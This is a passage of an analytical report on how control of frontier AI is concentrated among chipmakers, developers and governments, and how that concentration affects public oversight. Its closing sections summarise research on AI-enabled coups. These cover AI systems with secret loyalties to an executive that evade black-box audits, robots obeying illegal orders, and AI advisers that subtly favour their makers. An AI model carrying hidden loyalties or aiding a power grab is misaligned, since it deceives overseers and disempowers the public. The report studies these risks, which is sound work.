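# Concentrated control of frontier AI, and how it could be seen and governed

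## Who builds frontier AI and what it means to control it

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. There are only a few such companies, and they depend on an even smaller group of chip suppliers. These developers sell access to their models and also use them for their own research and engineering.

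Control of frontier AI is concentrated when few companies, and few people inside them, decide what the models can do, who may use them and for what. "Control" can refer to a data center, a company or a model, and a person can control one without controlling the other two.

### The companies at the frontier

Nobody keeps an official list of frontier developers. Epoch AI, which estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it, tracks five in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* traces the name SpaceXAI to the early 2026 merger of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, with his rocket company, SpaceX.

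*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a race between only three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its count differs from Epoch AI's because Epoch AI's five companies stand out for how much hardware they use, while Benaich, who invests in AI companies, ranks finished models by how well they perform.

Neither list includes a Chinese company, although several Chinese companies train large models. Benaich notes that DeepSeek's R1 overtook OpenAI's earlier model o1, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists a new Baidu model among the releases of November 2026. Whether such companies count as frontier developers depends on how strictly "near the highest level" is interpreted.

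### From chip to trained model

Training a model means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, code, images and other data, and adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. Each use of the finished model takes more arithmetic. The computing capacity for both is called compute, and most of it comes from specialized chips.

The chain therefore starts with chip design. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, and Huawei in China. Nvidia and AMD sell their chips to others. Google designs its TPUs for its own data centers, and Broadcom has long been its partner on them, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium chips for Amazon's data centers, with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

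None of the four American designers manufactures the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes an AI chip as having two main components, a processor and high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor on discs of silicon. The memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) says every leading AI chip still goes through TSMC's factories.

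The Dutch company ASML, further back in the supply chain, is even harder to replace. Its machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, can cost $300 million each, and RTÉ reports that no other company makes them.

These suppliers affect who gets to build a model, though they have no say in what it does. A shortage of memory or packaging limits how fast anyone can add compute and can determine which customers go without. Governments also act on this part of the supply chain. According to Epoch AI, China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory in 2024 until a new round of US export controls effectively closed that market.

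Finished chips go into data centers, and most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest data center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers use their chips in three broad ways. They rent them to other companies over the internet (except Meta, which has no cloud business), supply their own AI laboratories, and run AI inside their existing products, for instance to choose advertisements or answer search queries. Google DeepMind therefore gets only some of the chips that Google owns.

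OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from hyperscalers and from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, whose business is renting out AI chips.

| Developer | Models | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | Claude | Rents from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 from SpaceX |
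| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse | Its parent company, Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | SpaceX's own data centers |

Ownership of data centers and chips is loosely defined. Outside investors or the builder may own part of a data center through a joint venture, and a company may pledge its chips as security for a loan. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and credits rented compute to the cloud company, not to the developer that uses it.

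Since data centers hold a mixture of chips, comparing them takes a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which stands for the rated capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. If a company has $n_i$ chips of type $i$, and each can perform at most $r_i$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, then its compute in H100-equivalents is

$$C = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This figure is a maximum taken from the specification sheet, and it does not measure how busy the chips are or what they are working on.

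Once a developer has the compute, it trains the model. Much of the work happens before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. This makes the weights the most valuable thing a developer has, and they are also physically one of the easiest to copy.

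### Release and internal deployment

A developer can let outsiders use a finished model in several ways. The most common is to keep the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's and answer users' requests from there. The developer can then monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests, or switch it off.

A company can also offer different people different versions of a model. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable is broadly available, but software filters stop it from doing high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. When a filter is triggered, an older Claude model answers instead. Mythos has looser limits, and organizations have to apply for it. OpenAI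 likewise restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers.

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Baidu's new model. After publishing the weights, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, because copies are on other people's machines.

Developers also use their AI models for their own work. This is internal deployment, whether or not the developer also releases the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Yet one of the paper's first examples is Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic also sells. The example fits the paper's definition if "system" means the model together with the permissions it has inside the company, which no customer gets. The broader definition used here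 avoids this problem.

Those permissions may allow an internal model to read the company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs. Kwon and Casper add that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. An employee with the right permissions may also be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions.

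AI companies tend to use new systems internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the subject, starts from the expectation that they will do this with their most advanced systems. Some of this internal use is AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems, which makes current models an input to producing later ones.

### Three meanings of control

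Owning the hardware is the most tangible kind of control over frontier AI. The owner of a data center decides whom to rent it to and on what terms, and a developer that loses its data centers cannot train or serve models. But the owner does not normally decide what its tenants build.

Another kind of control is holding decision rights in the company, also known as control rights. Whoever holds these rights can appoint the managers and approve or cancel a release. Decision rights differ from a right to the company's profits, so someone can own a large stake in a company and have almost no influence over it.

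Another form of control is working access to the strongest model, meaning the ability to give it a task and get the result. Access ranges from that of an employee who can use a helpful-only version to that of a customer facing filters that block riskier requests. Someone can have good access without owning any chips or having a vote.

A frontier developer may run its models on a rival's machines. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Before merging with SpaceX, xAI had built Colossus 1 mainly for Grok, which competes with Claude. By the time of the deal, the merged company was training the next Grok at a second site, Colossus 2. The contract covers capacity at both sites and is worth up to $84.5 billion, but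 Anthropic can end it on three months' notice, according to a Chinese-language account of Reuters's reporting, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

Most of the decision rights at Anthropic lie with a trust, which can elect or remove a majority of the board, and with seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Owning the building does not put SpaceX in charge of the company, nor does buying shares put an investor in charge. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to place shares privately with Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which supply it with chips or data centers.

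Working access is distributed differently again. Outside the company, Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, have used it to search their code for flaws. They need not own any of Anthropic to use its technology in ways that an ordinary shareholder cannot.

One company sometimes controls all three. Google designs chips, owns data centers and has its own frontier laboratory, so a single decision by its leaders can affect them all.

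### Three kinds of concentration

"Concentration" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean how few companies hold a given capability, which varies along the supply chain. One company makes the lithography machines, three make the memory, and perhaps three or five train frontier models, depending on who is counting.

Control of frontier AI can be concentrated within a company. This depends on how many people have to agree before the company does something important, or how many can direct its strongest model without asking anyone else. The concentration can change while the number of companies stays the same. For example, a founder with 30% of the votes might acquire a majority and gain sole control of the company.

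It can also refer to the division of power between companies and governments. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that a small number of private companies make many of the consequential decisions about frontier AI, including how quickly to build it, what safeguards to use, and when to release it. States keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs such as chips, and the companies themselves. Concentration in this sense depends on the balance of power between the two rather than the number of actors, and that balance can shift either way. A government that took over every frontier developer would concentrate control in its own hands.

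Anthropic first deployed Mythos 5, an earlier version of Mythos, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government. Later in 2026 the model became unavailable, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations only after the government approved. The government affected who could use the model without owning the data centers or having a vote in the company.

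### What counts as oversight

Oversight here means the ability of an outside public body to learn of a problem and change what happens. Visibility is only the ability of people outside a developer to know what capabilities exist, who directs them and how they are used. A regulator that can see a dangerous practice but cannot stop it has visibility without oversight. The power to halt a project is not oversight either if the regulator does not know the project exists.

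Nuclear power is a familiar example of the learning half of oversight. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site, with real-time access to monitoring data. For AI models, the closest equivalent is often a test before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, both tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Oversight in this sense requires a public body, so only the institute's test could form part of it, and only if someone in government could have acted on a bad result.

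The definition also leaves out checks that a company builds into its own structure. Anthropic's trust, for example, may be able to replace most of the board, but it is not a public body.

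## How concentration can weaken public oversight

A public body can have all the legal powers it needs over a frontier developer and still not use them. Politicians may want the company's money. The regulator may rely on the company to explain the technology, and the army may rely on it for software. A penalty large enough to matter might also hurt the country more than the shareholders. These are separate mechanisms, though people who worry about concentration tend to conflate them, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

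### Money and political influence

The economist Luigi Zingales described the best-known mechanism in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017). A company with market power earns profits that competition would otherwise take away. It can use some of them to influence the rules, and it has more reason to do so than an ordinary company, because a change in the rules could end those profits. If this works, the rules protect the company's market power, and it can spend more of its profits on influence. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine banking family.

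Concentration in AI can reinforce itself through politics only if it makes a few owners very rich, they spend some of the money on politics, and the spending wins them decisions they would not otherwise have got.

In a speech at Yale University on November 12, 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed how such fortunes might arise. He argued that AI favors companies that can afford to keep investing, because it depends on data, computing power and constantly improving the models. If a few firms take most of the returns, he said, "the wealth of the managers and owners of these firms will surge", according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. Barr thought the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’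 In Labor Market*.

Barr also said that labor's share of US national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8%, from between 60% and 65% in the decades after World War II. The share has been falling since 2001, so AI can explain at most the latest part of the decline. Barr was describing a possibility, and said that vigorous competition has so far kept access to AI fairly broad. The speech was about market power and inequality rather than political influence, so it supports only the first step of Zingales's argument.

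OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the US watchdog group POGO. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a definition from the tax code while the other two follow the lobbying law. POGO puts the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

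Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Google and Microsoft spent roughly $6.5 million and $5 million in the first half of 2026, about as much as in earlier years. The AI developers are therefore largely catching up with the lobbying that older technology companies already did.

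These sums are small for such companies. Nvidia's market value is about $6 trillion, and a company a thousandth of that size could afford to spend $2 million a quarter on lobbying, so a company does not need market power to afford it. If concentration matters here, it is because a company with a lot to protect has more reason to lobby and officials are more likely to agree to speak with it.

Election spending was much larger. Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), an Arabic account of an investigation by The Intercept, describes two networks of political committees that spent $50.7 million during the 2026 primaries and about $8.5 million before the general election. OpenAI's president and investors in the company back one of them, Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation. People linked to Anthropic back the other, Public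 First, which favors stricter rules. In one New York congressional district, spending for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had drafted an AI bill, totaled $21.3 million.

Public First's existence shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A divided industry threatens oversight less than a united one, although both networks were trying, on behalf of their backers, to influence who would write the rules.

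It is much harder to show that the money changed any decision. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense does not show whether a proposal passed. A lobbying report that lists a bill also does not show whether the company supported it. Nor does the spending appear to have decided the elections. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said that support from AI political committees would make them less likely to back a candidate. The two networks put only about 5% of their direct spending into competitive general-election races. CursDeGuvernare's *SUA trebuie să se pregătească pentru efecte sociale posibile ale AI*, which draws on Reuters, attributes the results partly to a backlash against the rapid development of AI.

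On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI agreed at the White House to regulate their own development of AI, with internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae reports that President Trump called the pact "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it in court. The companies might have chosen this outcome for themselves, but lobbying may have had little to do with it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has also since sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy.

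### Dependence on industry expertise

Officials can also come to share an industry's view without anyone spending money on them. A shortage of independent experts can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. If most people who understand a technology work for the companies that sell it, a legislator who wants to learn about it will mostly hear from those companies.

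Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 people who testified, for a total of 15 hours, overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach traces how participants' accounts of what AI was and where it was going made some kinds of regulation seem sensible and others infeasible, or even anti-American.

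Leach takes a precedent for industry influencing a regulator without bribery from the legal scholar Ari Waldman's work on privacy. At more than fifteen hearings of another Senate committee between 2015 and 2020, technology executives presented privacy as a matter of users' choice and control. The Federal Trade Commission adopted the same idea, and in its guidance it often treated existing industry practices as possible ways to meet its standards.

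The AI hearings show who took part and how they talked, but not whether any senator would have acted differently after hearing from other people. People from the industry also do not necessarily defend it, and one of the six hearings was titled "Insiders' Perspectives".

Still, the dependence remains. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and on frameworks for overseeing their safety. OpenAI can reasonably have views on these subjects, and its staff may know more about them than the officials they lobby. But those officials then have to judge a company's own advice about how to examine it.

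Governments can build some expertise of their own, as the UK has done with its AI Security Institute. But expertise alone would not give regulators the information they lack about what the companies have.

### Dependence on a supplier

A government that buys AI may need the seller more than the seller needs it. The company can then set conditions on how officials use its models, and the government may hesitate to punish it for other misconduct. The best test of this so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

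US agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in classified government work, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

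Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. On March 6 the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

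Removing Claude was slow. Hegseth announced the phase-out on February 27, one day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in the war. Palantir, a defense software company, had integrated it into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. "These things are not just plug and play," Lauren Kahn, a former US defense official, told the BBC. On September 10 the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved elsewhere (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products only after a court ruling late that month, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

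By then the Pentagon had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier.

Hegseth had issued two designations, each under a different law, and Anthropic challenged them separately in court. On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

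The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the California case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case refers to the risk from "any person". The appeals court therefore did not require malicious intent. The majority pointed to an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

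Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce the designation that Lin struck down. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had overturned panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

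### Too important to punish?

Each side had power over the other in this dispute. Anthropic decided which lawful military uses of Claude to allow, and the Pentagon took more than six months to end its reliance on a supplier it had publicly called a security risk. Some Pentagon employees used Anthropic's powerful Mythos models throughout that time, according to the BBC's sources. The government shut Anthropic out of a market and pressed other companies in that market to drop it too.

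The sanction did not ruin Anthropic. The company puts the lost business at billions of dollars, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Even so, the Pentagon punished the only supplier of the frontier models its classified systems then relied on, at the start of a war. This is strong evidence that frontier developers are not yet too important to sanction.

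The Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer limits on its own conduct, and one of those limits protected Americans from mass surveillance. Its great power over the developer is not evidence that public oversight works, because a state can have such power without using any of it to protect the public.

The ruling may also make it harder for companies to refuse government demands. The government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would count as a supply chain risk if it threatened to cut off an agency over unpaid bills.

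### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds in late 2025.

Participants estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, for risks within their own expertise. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments carry on as before, and once assuming that these institutions make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

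| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralization ranked fourth in severity, but a gap of 0.02 points is too small to be meaningful. Its estimated chance of catastrophe was 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). When all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization, placing it behind only weapons and cyberattacks.

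The percentages are hard to interpret. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (less than 2% of Nvidia's market value), or something like the global collapse of democracy. The category also combined concentrated power with unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert worried only about inequality, as Barr was at Yale, could give it a high score without thinking oversight was in danger.

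The ranking shows that many people who work on AI take concentrated power as seriously as cyberattacks. The experts did not rate the mechanisms by which that power could weaken a regulator, so the ranking cannot tell us how this would happen.

Breaking up the large developers could reduce the concentration of power, one of the panel's main worries. But more competitors could add to another of its main worries, competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result.

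### The case for having few developers

Supervising three companies is easier than supervising three hundred, because a regulator with a small staff can get to know each one well and has fewer laboratories to inspect. Saeri and colleagues add that safeguards in the model itself can reduce many kinds of harm at once, whereas measures taken by its users may come too late or be too small in scale. When only a few companies train the most capable models, a regulator knows where to apply those safeguards.

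Some disasters also need only one careless developer. Suppose that each of $n$ developers has the same independent chance $p$ of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each developer has a 2% chance of causing an accident, a figure chosen only for illustration, then the chance of at least one accident is 5.9% with three developers and about 45% with thirty. Concentrating development in three companies would increase the overall risk only if it raised each company's chance above about 18%, roughly nine times the original figure. This calculation favors concentration because it ignores that thirty smaller developers might build weaker, less dangerous AI models, and that an accident at a giant could be much worse.

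Competition can also make each developer less careful. A company that slows down to make its models safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else, as Saeri and colleagues note. A company with fewer rivals close behind loses less by waiting. Companies may also need to cooperate on safety, which competition law can hinder. In 2026, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

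Finally, rivalry among a few strong companies limits the power of each. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models to replace Claude. Leading the Future faced a network whose backers had ties to a competitor. A small group that wanted to use AI to seize power would also face rivals with comparable systems.

Easier supervision and a slower race are arguments for having as few companies as possible, perhaps only one, but rivalry requires several. The most defensible number is probably a handful of competing developers, which is close to what already exists.

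But competitors can undermine a company's safeguards as easily as its abuses. Hegseth wanted "any lawful use" in all of the department's AI contracts, so the companies that replaced Anthropic presumably accepted terms that it had refused. If so, competition freed the department from some limits that protected the public.

### Which mechanisms survive

Having only three companies to supervise helps least when a regulator depends on industry expertise, because it still cannot judge what they tell it. Concentration may even make this problem worse, since fewer employers of experts can mean fewer people who are free to contradict them. Rivals can sometimes expose each other's false claims, but they have little reason to expose an assumption they all share.

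Governments also still depend on their suppliers, mainly because replacing one is expensive and slow. This dependence is stronger when the alternatives are worse. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of everyone else, the Pentagon would have faced a much harder choice in the middle of a war.

The claim that some companies are too important to punish looks weak for frontier developers now. It could hold for a company like ASML, which has no substitute, or for a cloud provider that several developers rely on, depending on how concentrated computing power is. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not test either case.

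AI companies have money and are spending more of it on politics, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show that they bought weaker oversight, which would complete Zingales's circle. When the companies disagree, their influence may partly cancel out. The danger is greater where they agree, for example in opposing a legal duty that would be expensive for all of them. A case in which officials dropped such a rule because of the companies' pressure would be convincing evidence, but spending totals alone cannot establish that this happened.

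## The extreme case: a small group using AI to seize power

Lobbying and dependence on suppliers leave a government in place but make it worse at supervising AI companies. In the extreme case, a small group uses AI to take over the government itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Their argument concerns future AI systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

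### Why coups have needed so many people

A general who announces a coup needs soldiers to follow orders, and soon afterwards needs officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on other people, which spreads power through society. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where discontent after a military coup became so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government.

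Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Davidson's explanation, which comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, is that soldiers do not want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. If they believe everyone else has accepted the new rulers, they accept them too, even if most of them preferred the old ones. The same tendency protects the government in a mature democracy, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal as well.

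A coup can also be gradual. An elected leader may remove the checks on their power one at a time, as Davidson says happened in Venezuela. This takes fewer soldiers than a sudden coup, but it needs many judges, legislators and civil servants to cooperate.

AI would remove a small group's need for cooperation only if it replaced the people who can refuse. The group would still need soldiers if AI only made them more effective, but not if robots could do their whole job.

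### Systems that obey one leader

The first risk factor in the report is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Similar systems in government offices would replace the officials who can delay or report an improper instruction.

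None of this has to be secret. The US Constitution limits the president's control of the military, but its drafters did not foresee an army of machines. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that he could not be confident the Constitution's text would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

An outsider would need to know whose illegal orders the systems would follow, and how many armed systems one person controls, to notice the danger. Some of this should be in the model specification, the developer's description of how it wants a system to behave. Someone independent would also have to test whether the system follows the specification. But a legislature could learn all of this and still lack the votes to stop the deployment.

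### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought considers executives of a leading AI company the most likely people to arrange this, although an official or a foreign government might also try. It would be difficult now because many employees work on each model and some of them would probably notice. Automating AI research could remove those employees from the process. If AI systems that obeyed an executive did most of the development work, they could build the hidden loyalty into each new generation of models, including ones that an army or a ministry later bought.

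*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside testing rarely exposes a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditors know whom it favors, and even then not reliably. Inspecting the training data does reveal it.

An outsider would therefore need the training data, the code that produced it, a record of who changed what, and access to the model's internals. An ordinary customer gets none of these, even if the customer is a defense ministry.

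However, the evidence could last a long time. Davidson told AXRP that someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. An executive considering such a plan could not know whether it would stay hidden.

### Exclusive access

The third risk factor is that a few people might have much stronger AI than anyone else. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink as training costs rise, and warns that the first to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the others. A government might also merge the developers into a single national project for security reasons.

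Access could narrow inside each company too. A developer may have good reasons to keep a dangerous model from the public and from most of its own staff. Anthropic, for example, restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations. But chief executives and heads of state can demand exceptions for themselves. Once AI systems do the research, fewer employees need the strongest model for their work.

In this case, an outsider would need to know what the best unreleased model can do, who can use it without restrictions, for what purposes, and with how much compute. Test results for released models provide none of this information.

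Each risk factor makes the others worse. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide an AI system's secret loyalty from auditors with weaker AI. A secretly loyal system could do its best work only for the person it serves, which would give that person exclusive access to its full capabilities even if thousands of others used the same model.

### Concentration without a coup

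A few people could also gain this much power without overthrowing anyone. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, written for the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

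A group could meet each condition in several ways. It might acquire power through better models, through more chips, or by combining AI with something it already has, such as a police force. It could disempower people politically, economically, by force, or by controlling what they know. Its position could become entrenched because rulers no longer need a coalition of senior officials, because workers and soldiers have lost their bargaining power, or because society depends on AI systems it cannot replace.

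Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a "warning shot". By their definition, it was far from the extreme case, since the Pentagon could replace Claude and Anthropic could go to court.

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, takes a still wider view and warns of a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Power grabs are one route to that future, and economic forces are another. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. A third route is "epistemic interference", in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening and organize against it, for instance because they rely on AI advisers that subtly favor the companies that made them.

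In a fictional scenario from the same article, a company called Apex AI wins seats on a government council and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035, its executives and those of one other company steer every major decision and could seize control outright, but they do not need to.

| Account | Outcome | Is a coup necessary? | Must it be lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A small group illegally takes power over a country | Yes, though it can be gradual | No, but AI could make it so |
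| Stead and Hobbs | A majority of people are severely disempowered | No | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours | A handful of people make all the important decisions about the future | No | Likely, but not part of the definition |

A coup is the easiest of these to recognize because somebody breaks the law. The Apex scenario involves no lawbreaking, so a regulator watching for a coup would miss it. The broader definitions are also hard to use as warnings, because observers could argue for years over which decisions are important, and by the time they could be sure that a group's power was irreversible, it would be too late to act.

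### How large a lead would it take?

Forethought gives no figure for the lead a group would need. It thinks the risk is much higher if a single developer is dominant, but its argument does not require one.

The importance of a lead depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that two companies improve along the same curve, that one is $\tau$ months ahead, and that capability doubles every $d$ months. The leader's advantage is then

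$$R = 2^{\tau/d}$$

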